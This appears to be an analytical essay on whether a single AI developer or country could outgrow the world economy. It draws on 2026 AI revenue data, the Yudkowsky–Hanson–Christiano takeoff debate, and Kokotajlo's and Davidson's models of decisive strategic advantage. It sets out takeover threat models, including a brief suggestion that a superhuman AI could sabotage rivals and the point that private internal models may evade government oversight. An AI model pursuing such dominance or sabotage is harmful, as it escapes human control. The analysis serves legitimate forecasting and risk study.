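| October or November 2026 | 50 | 81 |

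OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) put its annualized revenue above $40 billion in August 2026. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion in October, a correction that shows how unreliable such numbers can be. Growth then stopped, at least for a while. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), annualized revenue at the end of November was where it had been two months earlier, and OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

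Anthropic has grown about ninefold or tenfold in each of the past three years. Its quarterly accounts are firmer evidence than run rates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put the run rate at $81 billion at the end of October. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reported that this was $10 billion more than a month before, so growth in October was about as fast as in the third quarter.

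From the end of 2023 to October 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate doubled more than nine times, about once every three and a half months. Nvidia's revenue doubled three times in three years. Doubling is easier from a starting point of $100 million, but Anthropic also added more than $70 billion in ten months, which is extraordinary for a company of any size.

The record since 2021 partly supports both sides of that year's exchange. Year by year, Anthropic's revenue has followed a smooth exponential curve, as Christiano expected, but he greatly underestimated the speed. If revenue from AI coding tools had doubled every year from $10 million in 2021, it would have reached about $320 million in 2026, and it is now many times that. Most of the money has come from software and office work, where a company can adopt a new tool without asking a regulator. Yudkowsky had said that if he bet on a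 sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated industry like coding.

Anthropic's annualized revenue equals 0.07% of gross world product, about the same as Microsoft's in 2000, and OpenAI's equals 0.04%. Anthropic's share of the world economy is smaller than its revenue figure because it pays other companies for computing. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes the costs of stock-based pay and a charitable matching program, was 15% of revenue in the third quarter. Including wages and depreciation, its value added might be about a quarter of revenue, or 0.017% of gross world product. Its value added would have to double about 12.5 times relative to everyone else's to reach half of the world economy.

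Anthropic's reported losses are a poor guide to its share of the world economy, because they came mostly from accounting charges. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. Most of its $23.3 billion loss in the third quarter of 2026 also came from an accounting charge, for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The operating loss that quarter was $567 million.

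### When would revenue reach 1% and 10%?

One percent of gross world product is $1.18 trillion a year, and 10% is $11.8 trillion. The next table shows when revenue, not value added, would reach those levels if recent growth continued. It holds gross world product at its 2025 level. If the world economy grew 5% a year in dollars, the dates in the first, second and fourth rows would be at most a few months later.

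| Assumption | Revenue reaches 1% | Revenue reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps growing 12-fold a year | late 2027 | late 2028 |
| Anthropic keeps growing 47% a quarter | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Anthropic keeps adding $10 billion a month | about 2036 | about 2124 |
| OpenAI keeps up its average pace for 2026 | early 2030 | spring 2032 |

October's figures fit the second and third rows equally well, but the dates those rows give for reaching 10% are more than ninety years apart. One year's growth rate isn't enough to tell which row is closer to the truth. Fast-growing companies nearly always slow down, and Anthropic has already started to. At its third-quarter pace, its revenue would double 2.2 times in the next year. If the number of doublings then halved every year, to 1.1, 0.55 and so on, the total would be 4.4. Revenue would pass 1% of gross world product in about three years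 and level off near 1.5%, which is about twice the level of General Motors in 1955 but far short of a takeover.

Customers' budgets are one limit on Anthropic's revenue. Revenue of 1% of gross world product would equal about a fifth of what the world now spends on information technology. Revenue of 10% would equal about a fifth of all wages, since wages make up roughly half of gross world product. To earn that much, Anthropic would have to sell more than better software. Customers would have to pay it to do a large part of the work that people now do.

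Computing power is another limit. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year. If computing took half its revenue, these commitments would support average revenue of about $220 billion, or less than 0.2% of gross world product. Anthropic can sign more contracts and get more out of each chip, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. It already pays extra for computing at short notice, which Nolan gives as the main reason for the operating loss.

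Competition also pushes prices down. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Growth can stop within weeks, even for a company with a famous product, as OpenAI's did in the autumn. Anthropic warned investors that its own growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

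### Investment and growth

Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year on data centers and other capital, most of it for AI. This is a little over 0.5% of gross world product. It is also about 2% of American output, roughly five times the Manhattan Project's peak share, although some of the spending is abroad. Investment on this scale fits Christiano's forecast much better than Yudkowsky's, and makes it harder for a small team to find a cheap improvement that everyone else has missed.

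The effect on growth is much harder to see. Axios reported in November 2026 that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of investment in AI. But building a data center raises output even if the AI inside is useless. Productivity is a better sign of whether AI helps people produce more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

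The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by about $100 billion during 2026, less than 0.1% of gross world product. Customers may gain far more than they pay, especially if competition keeps prices low, as Yudkowsky noted in 2021. But world economic growth is still close to 3%, far below the 19% in Christiano's test and the 10% that would have impressed Yudkowsky. Christiano did not expect such growth this early, so its absence fits all three views.

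If the recent growth of AI revenue did continue, Christiano's test could fail without any sudden jump. Suppose the rest of the economy grows 3% a year while AI adds output that starts very small and multiplies by a constant factor g every year. World output first begins to double within a single year when AI output has reached a fraction

0.97 / (g − 2)

of everything else. For world output to have doubled over the previous four years by then, this fraction must be at least about 0.8. That requires g to be no more than about 3.2. An AI sector that tripled every year, as OpenAI did, would pass the test, and one that grew 4.6-fold a year, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, would fail it.

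This is not a forecast, because no sector could keep up such growth until it was as large as the rest of the economy. But it separates the smoothness of progress from its speed, which Christiano's test combines. Progress can be perfectly smooth and still be too fast for governments and competitors to respond.

### The bet behind $1.75 trillion

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported a first-day valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion. That is about 22 times the company's annualized revenue and 0.4% of the world's productive capital. The valuation reflects expected future profits and does not measure the company's share of world output.

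Investors are making a large but fairly conventional bet. At 25 times yearly profits, the company needs to earn $70 billion a year to justify its valuation. With a 25% profit margin, that would take revenue of $280 billion, or 0.24% of gross world product. Investors who expect the shares to keep rising are counting on more than this, but still on results like those of a very successful technology company.

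Anthropic's investors do not seem to be paying for a chance at world domination. Half of the world's productive capital is worth about $200 trillion, so even a 1% chance of owning it would be worth $2 trillion, which is more than all of Anthropic is worth. The imaginary investors in UberTool would have considered Anthropic cheap if they had believed in local takeoff as strongly as Yudkowsky did in 2008.

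This is weak evidence against a takeover, however. Investors may think that a government would seize the winnings, or that shares would be worthless in a world run by an AI. They would also have little say in how the company used a decisive lead. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Neither form of control carries any right to profits. If Anthropic did pull away from everyone else, a few people would control it, and they need not have paid for that control.

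### Is one developer pulling away?

OpenAI had about 20 times Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2023, but three years later Anthropic has 1.6 times OpenAI's. This very large lead disappeared in less than three years, as Hanson would expect. Someone who fears a takeoff could reply that Anthropic's revenue rose about 3.6-fold relative to OpenAI's in 2026, and that another such year would leave OpenAI far behind.

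Revenue is only a rough guide to technical ability. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none of the three is far ahead of the others. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has about three times the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI combined, mostly from advertising, so it can afford to keep competing even if its AI sells less well.

Developers with less money trail the leaders by only months. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average, and later that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue doubles in about five and a half months, so the followers are behind by roughly the time the leader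 takes to double. Britain's closest followers in the nineteenth century were behind by a similar number of doublings, although both the lag and the doubling time are now perhaps a hundred times shorter.

One way to catch up is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a laboratory that sells access to its models helps its rivals catch up, which is close to Hanson's dilemma between secrecy and revenue. Rivals that depend on distillation cannot overtake the leaders, and they may fall further behind if the leaders learn to block it.

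Anthropic also depends on other companies for its computing. By September 2026 it had committed to $518 billion of computing that it largely could not cancel, according to Dina. Google supplies some of it, competes with Anthropic's models and has billions of dollars invested in the company. Amazon is also a supplier and an investor. If Anthropic keeps growing, its suppliers will grow with it, which will slow the rise in its share of the economy.

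Some leads have lasted. In 2021 Christiano guessed that Nvidia would not keep its large lead in AI chips, because Google was catching up quickly. Nvidia still dominates the market, and its revenue has grown enormously since then. Being hard to copy seems to matter more than being first, and a chip business with years of software and manufacturing experience is harder to copy than an AI model.

Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. The leading laboratories have stronger systems than the ones they sell, and outsiders do not know exactly how much stronger. Keeping a model private protects it from distillation, and its owner can still use it for research. Yudkowsky expected the most dangerous system to be a prototype not yet turned into a product. The narrow gap between public models is therefore good evidence that no company dominates the market, but weaker evidence about the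 gap between unreleased models.

### Who can switch off whose models

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the president's executive order of that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

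Although Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than that of any company its size, the government took its best products off the market for nearly three weeks. Unlike the East India Company, which had an army thousands of miles from London, Anthropic has its offices and most of its staff in the United States and relies on American courts to enforce its contracts for computing. For now, the government clearly has power over the company, as Hanson's picture of firms under law would suggest.

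The episode is less reassuring about a model used only inside the company. Officials can see a product on sale and order its owner to withdraw it, but they may not learn about a private system in time to act. If the government can decide who gets the most advanced models, it could also keep them for itself, and its country already accounts for a quarter of the world economy.

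## How a leader could outgrow the rest of the world

A country or company that kept its best AI to itself might come to dominate without any sudden breakthrough. Two proposals try to show how. In both, technology improves smoothly but so fast that a lead of a few months or years, which would normally mean little, becomes overwhelming.

### A short lead in a fast world

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world. People often take the forecast to rule out such a takeover, because many projects would advance together and copy one another.

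He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He estimates that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. No country ever had a 30-year lead over all its rivals, so none could try. But if technology moves 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of progress take only 0.3 to 3 years, and technology companies are sometimes that far ahead. These comparisons are guesses, and they are mostly about winning battles, which is not enough to govern the defeated countries.

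In Kokotajlo's model, a project can get this far ahead by hoarding innovations. Each project uses all public innovations plus its own secret ones, so the leader needs more secret innovations than any single rival but does not have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. He expected the leading AI companies to "go quiet" and live off investors or governments, as DeepMind was already losing its parent company around a billion dollars a year. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people and ordinary institutions. Rivals could pool their research, but he thought this would be harder to organize than a trade embargo, and that a successful coalition would be another project.

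In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks cut the lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but his multipliers give only 5 to 50 years. Six months would equal 30 years of that progress only if technology moved 60 times as fast as it did then.

### Ideas and years

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake a few months later. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

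Suppose public research produces 100 ideas a year and the leading project has hoarded 300, which puts it three years ahead. AI then raises public research to 900 ideas a year, so the same 300 ideas put the project only four months ahead. If the project adds 100 secret ideas a year, it will be eight months ahead after three more years. To be three years ahead again, it would need 2,700 secret ideas, a total it would reach 24 years after the AI speedup.

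Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, each car accelerates under its own power. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

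A commenter asked whether the power to take over depends on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "maybe". Even if it does, the original argument still fails. In the example, 30 years of progress at the old pace is 3,000 ideas, so a hoard of 300 is as inadequate after the speed-up as before it.

He concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread. But he thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to gain one. He chose that figure by judgment and did not derive it from his model. In the example, a project that found 300 of every 1,000 new ideas would need nine years to hoard 3,000, or somewhat less if its secrets also sped up its research. He added that a company might take over a government by lobbying and intrigue, which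 would require a much smaller lead than fighting it.

### How a fixed delay becomes a growing gap

If a follower repeats the leader's path exactly L years later, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is the factor by which the leader has grown in the last L years. Under steady exponential growth, this ratio stays constant. At 3% a year, a leader who is half a year ahead is always about 1.5% larger. If the growth rate rises, the ratio rises too, even though the delay stays the same.

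The usual formula for superexponential growth is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b),

where Y is output, a sets the overall speed and b is above zero. The larger Y becomes, the higher its percentage growth rate, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If the leader has τ years left until that date, its output is proportional to τ^(−1/b). The follower has τ + L years left, so

leader's output / follower's output = ((τ + L) / τ)^(1/b).

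The table uses b = 1 and a lead of half a year.

| Leader's time to the infinite point | Time until the leader's output next doubles | Leader's output divided by follower's | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 | 52% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 | 67% |
| 0.05 years (18 days) | 9 days | 11 | 92% |
| about 2 days | about 1 day | 99 | 99% |

The leader is only slightly ahead until the last months, and reaches 99% when its output is doubling in a day. The formula is least reliable at this point. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade, and the date has now passed. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts this forecast and treats the date of an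 AI explosion as uncertain too, so a real leader would not know its τ.

Each round of self-improvement also takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they design. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the time per round shrinks toward zero fast enough. He thinks the time per round is much more likely to reach some minimum, in which case growth would settle into a very fast exponential and later level off as the technology reached its limits.

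On such a path, the gap created by a six-month lead would widen, stay constant for a while, and then close when the follower reached the same limits. The leader could still dominate before the gap closed. If its output doubled every 27 days for six months, that output would be about 100 times the follower's.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) applies the same mechanism to poor countries. In its central scenario, growth in the richest economies approaches 18% a year over 15 years, and poorer countries automate ten years later. Average income in the developing world ends up at about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay, which makes sense because an economy growing 18% a year expands about fivefold in ten years. Inequality would increase enormously, but the leaders would be a large group of countries rather than a single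 actor.

### Could one country produce 99% of world output?

In his August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson applied superexponential growth to whole countries. A country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers today, but after AGI it could do so by building more computers and robots. *Explosive growth from AI automation* explains why this would make growth accelerate. Twice as many machines and workers produce twice as much with the same technology, and a larger economy also improves its technology faster, so output more than doubles.

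Larger countries would then grow faster than smaller ones, and a modest lead could grow into more than 99% of world output. Davidson's example is a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At 3% annual growth, it is about 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large.

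Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States has about 25% of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader must first get above 50% of world output. He thinks the United States could do so through its lead in AI, and points out that Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. A similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would raise the US share to about 72%.

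The British comparison overstates how much a leader could outgrow the rest of the world through industrialization, because it starts long before industrialization. Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's output grew only 3.3-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same gain would take the United States to 52% of world output and China, which starts at 20%, to 45%. A bloc could reach half more easily. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have 50.5%, but they would lose this majority if any one of them left.

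No country makes everything it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in about 11 days. A leader might accept such a loss, threaten to end trade to get better terms, or gradually reduce its dependence on other countries.

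Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and he notes that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model helped others reproduce it. American AI would also be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. It might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, which would build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to ban sales that American companies badly wanted to make.

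Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but, in Forethought's summary, "only if it was trying hard to do so". He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power could also try, using obedient AI to run the government and block trade.

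A bloc's members might hesitate, though, because some of them could be outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal actors outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might prevent such a split, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Stated American policy is close to the opposite of hoarding AI. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI will separate leading countries from the rest as industrialization did, and says the administration is "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Exports would make the United States richer, but they would also spread the technology that a country would need to keep to itself to outgrow everyone else. The report mostly leaves AGI aside, so the policy might change if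 AGI seemed close.

### Sunlight nobody owns

Davidson's second argument is that a country could seize resources that nobody yet controls. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could become far richer than any economy limited to Earth.

Expanding into space would increase the leader's share of world output only if the leader took an even larger share of the resources there. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the sunlight, especially if others saw the danger and hurried into space too. Davidson is unsure whether the first to arrive could take almost everything.

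Space could also make a temporary lead permanent, though it would not necessarily help a country gain dominance in the first place. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Once its technology stops improving, the others catch up and its share falls. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system by then, it will still control most resources.

### Could a company or a small country do it?

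Davidson thought a company was less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still found it "strikingly plausible" that one could. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up.

Davidson supposed that a company starts with $1 trillion of factories and robots. To match the world's roughly $400 trillion in nine months, its capital would have to double about once a month. He expected capital to double in around a year soon after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that AI might greatly improve its own software before this stage, and that much better AI could design machines that reproduce faster.

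Kokotajlo went further in a public exchange with Davidson. He thought that with a six-month lead in the intelligence explosion, China or perhaps even Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. A company might do the same by selling medicines, software and films and spending the money on materials and labor for a robot economy. He argued that foreign engineers would need months to take a product apart and copy it. If the leader was moving at 100 times the normal speed, their copy would be obsolete before they finished. Fewer secrets would also leak once AIs had replaced the people who knew them.

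Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier begins with extra clues. Kokotajlo answered that the others would not have comparable AI in time. Davidson granted that in a takeoff as fast as Kokotajlo imagined, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who were much smarter and thought four times as fast. But he expected software progress to slow down eventually, which would let followers obtain AI about as good as the leader's. If the leader still needed years to build its factories, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the factories to multiply while the software was still improving.

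The two also disagreed about how much power suppliers would have. Davidson pointed out that ASML could turn down a poor offer and wait six months for the second-best AI company. Kokotajlo replied that a superhuman AI could outbid ASML for its parts, hire away its staff or sabotage the rival AI company. Davidson considered sabotage the strongest argument, because ASML would then have no other AI company to wait for.

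Kokotajlo's example of Israel is weak, and he partly conceded this. He thought the United States, with over ten times Israel's computing power, would probably catch up quickly, but asked Davidson to suppose that it did not. His fastest route for a company relied on AI designing microscopic robots within three months, which he gave a chance of between 5% and 50%. By the end of the exchange, Davidson still thought a single company probably would not outgrow the rest of the world, but he found the idea more plausible than before.

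### What could slow the leader down

The evidence that AI research could speed itself up has become stronger since these proposals appeared. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review estimates of r, the return to research effort, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* If r is above 1, fully automated research expands its own workforce faster than new ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates. Central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed that high and nothing else interfered, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at today's pace.

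Several things could prevent an explosion driven by software alone. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and automated researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that such an explosion cannot happen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI must become both cheaper to run and more capable. Without capability gains, the tasks AI cannot do will hold back research. Growth also slows if AI doesn't become cheaper to run, because the number of automated researchers stays fixed.

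Even extremely fast software progress might not produce fast economic growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy as a chain of tasks in which the slowest ones limit total output. For example, suppose all tasks are equally important and the elasticity of substitution (how easily one task can make up for another) is one half. If machines do 90% of the tasks infinitely fast and people do the rest as before, output rises only tenfold. It could rise a hundredfold if all displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks, but retraining nine-tenths of the workforce would take much longer than six months.

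Jones and Tonetti expect annual growth of only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues as it has in the past. In their extreme case, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not speed up much until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that limit it.

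Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones expects. The blogger predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. But if a follower is six months behind on the same path, the leader is only 6% larger at 13% growth and 14% larger at 30%. Even 30% growth is much too slow for such a short lead to bring dominance.

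Physical capital also matters in other models. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that output can become infinite in finite time if data and capital accumulate together, but not if only one of them does. A laboratory with the best AI and the most data would still need an enormous number of machines.

### Copying at human speed or machine speed

A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) helps make the dispute about diffusion more precise. The follower does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction δ of its gap with the leader every month. Suppose the leader's research would otherwise widen the gap by an amount v each month. The gap then stops growing when the two effects balance, at

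gap = v / δ.

If δ is 10% and the leader gains one month's worth of ordinary progress every month, it ends up ten months ahead. If AI makes v 100 times as large and copying stays as slow as before, the gap grows toward 1,000 months, or about 83 years of ordinary progress. If copying also becomes 100 times as fast, the gap stays at ten months. Kokotajlo expects something like the 1,000-month gap, and Davidson expects something closer to the ten-month gap, at least for followers with good AI of their own. Evidence from the mills of nineteenth-century Europe does little to settle the disagreement, because people did both the inventing and the copying.

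Secrecy may also slow the leader down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) simulates three laboratories. When they share little, the gap between them grows gradually, and the first superintelligence arrives 6.1 years after the first AGI. When they share a lot, they can sustain accelerating progress together, though none could alone, and the interval shrinks to 2.8 years even with 20% less effort. Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, so they are not a forecast. The risk to a secretive leader is still real, because its rivals might overtake it by sharing with one another.

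Copying a finished AI system is also different from using it throughout an economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a dispute about how quickly AI would be adopted. Some expect regulation, liability and construction to delay adoption for years, while others think sufficiently capable AI could remove many of these obstacles itself. Slow adoption would also slow the leader's growth and give followers more time to catch up.

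### What the others would do in the meantime

Davidson deliberately left out war, a large omission in an argument about how one country could dominate the world. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia because Russia could destroy American cities. Davidson accepted that his essay should have addressed this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to remove its rivals' ability to strike back. Another commenter added that the leading country might eventually have most of its industry in space, where it would suffer little harm from a nuclear attack on the country's territory.

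Until then, rivals would have a strong reason to act. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of one country gaining a decisive lead could prompt others to threaten or take preemptive action. Davidson's peaceful route therefore requires rivals to let one economy outgrow theirs without intervening. Kokotajlo's case of a small country with a six-month head start requires even more restraint, since rivals could use a blockade to cut off the raw materials it needs.

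Governments could also interfere in less violent ways. If American companies built their robots in Germany, the German government could tax what the robots produced. The company in Davidson's example would also have to persuade its own government not to seize its factories, regulate them or break up the business. It could perhaps hide its progress in software, but not a stock of factories that doubled every month. After five months it would own $32 trillion of physical capital, or 8% as much as the rest of the world, and its government would have less than four months to stop it before it caught up with the rest of the world.

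## Whether the historical record applies to self-improving AI

No company has ever doubled its factories every month, and no invention has ever given one small group half of world output. Concluding that such events are unlikely requires a way to estimate the chance of something without precedent. The simplest is Laplace's rule of succession, which gave 17% for Hanson's four great transitions. It represents complete ignorance by initially treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n cases without a success, high rates become less likely, and the average rate, weighted by probability, is 1/(n + 2). If s of the cases were successes, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

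The answer depends almost entirely on which cases one counts. The first two numbers of cases in the table are round figures for illustration.

| Reference class | Cases | Takeovers | Estimated chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial ventures | 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Large research projects | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Humans, farming and industry | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| The same three, with the first humans as a takeover | 3 | 1 | 40% |
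| The same three and the origin of life, with life and humans as takeovers | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The last row is close to Yudkowsky's view. In his reprinted debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two earlier occasions when something took over the world. He said he did not mean farming or industry, so he presumably meant the origin of life and the rise of humans. Hanson did not dispute the first example, and wrote that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other.

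Estimates from the same history thus differ 5,000-fold. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, complained that everyone who takes an outside view picks a different reference class. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compared superintelligence to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Hanson compared it to farming and industry. An online commenter compared it to beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true. Yudkowsky took this disagreement as a sign that the old cases are too unlike the new one.

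The rows also give the chances of different events. The 0.01% is for one venture, while the 20% is for a whole transition in which thousands of ventures take part. Under the rule, the chance that at least one of the next m cases succeeds after n failures is m/(n + m + 1). With 10,000 failed ventures and 100 AI projects still to come, that is 1%, and with 1,000 projects it is 9%. Yudkowsky used the rule similarly. AI researchers keep trying more powerful methods and none has set off an intelligence explosion, so he thought the next one probably would not either. But he gave a much higher chance that one of them would in the coming decades.

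### Ten thousand ventures or ten

Laplace's rule assumes that the cases are independent, like separate tosses of a coin, but past ventures were not independent. They all employed human researchers, bought from the same kinds of suppliers and lost secrets in the same ways. If one of these shared conditions kept them all small, 10,000 ventures provide little more evidence than one about what would happen without that condition.

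By a standard correction from survey statistics, n cases carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two cases. With a correlation of only 0.1, 10,000 ventures count as about ten independent ones, and the rule gives 8% instead of 0.01%. A million ventures would also count as about ten.

The rule also assumes that every venture had the same chance of becoming dominant, though most never had any. A bakery that stays small, for example, is no evidence about whether a machine that can do research will become dominant. When outcomes are as unequal as in venture capital, one extreme case can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, so a long run of ordinary cases is weak evidence that no extreme one will come.

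But the rule also doesn't account for how close past ventures came, and none came close. General Motors had about 0.4% of gross world product in 1955 and would have needed 125 times as much to reach half. If company sizes follow a power law in which companies twice as large are half as common, and General Motors was the largest of 10,000 ventures, the chance that the next venture reaches half of gross world product is about one in 1.25 million. The rule gives one in 10,000. The lower estimate is reliable only if the same power law holds far beyond the size of any company so far.

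### How strong the evidence would have to be

Even a very low starting probability can rise quickly if the evidence is specific enough. Bayes' rule gives the new odds as

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false).

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, like the ratio of an actor's output to everyone else's. Raising a probability from 0.01% to 50% therefore takes 13.3 doublings of the odds, and raising an actor's share of the economy from 0.01% to 50% takes the same number of doublings of the output ratio.

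If AI starts to speed up AI research, that might be only weak evidence that a local takeoff is coming, since AI could also speed up research in many laboratories at once. For someone who thinks the speedup has a 90% chance of happening if a local takeoff is coming and a 60% chance if it is not, seeing it raises the odds of a local takeoff by a factor of only 1.5. The evidence would be far stronger if one laboratory's progress became ten times as fast for a year while every rival stayed at the old pace. If the chance of seeing that is 50% with a local takeoff coming and 1% without one, the odds rise 50-fold.

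| Starting probability | Factor needed to reach 50% | After AI speeds up research (1.5) | After one laboratory alone speeds up (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.015% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 4 | 27% | 93% |

Multiplying these factors is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten good test results for one company's models are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Persuasive arguments are evidence too, but people also find them for false forecasts. If people find a persuasive argument for one false forecast in ten, such an argument can raise the odds that a forecast is true at most tenfold.

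Doubt about whether the record applies at all can matter more than any of this. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI belongs with the 10,000 ventures and thinks that a takeover has a 20% chance if it does not. The total is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2%,

and almost all of it comes from the second term. To get below 1%, this person would have to be more than 95% sure that the record applies. Hanson put the chance that his series of growth modes would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half. That series is about how fast the world economy grows, not about who leads it. But if he were as unsure about the fate of first movers, he could stay below 1% only by giving a takeover less than a 2 to 4% chance even where the old pattern broke down.

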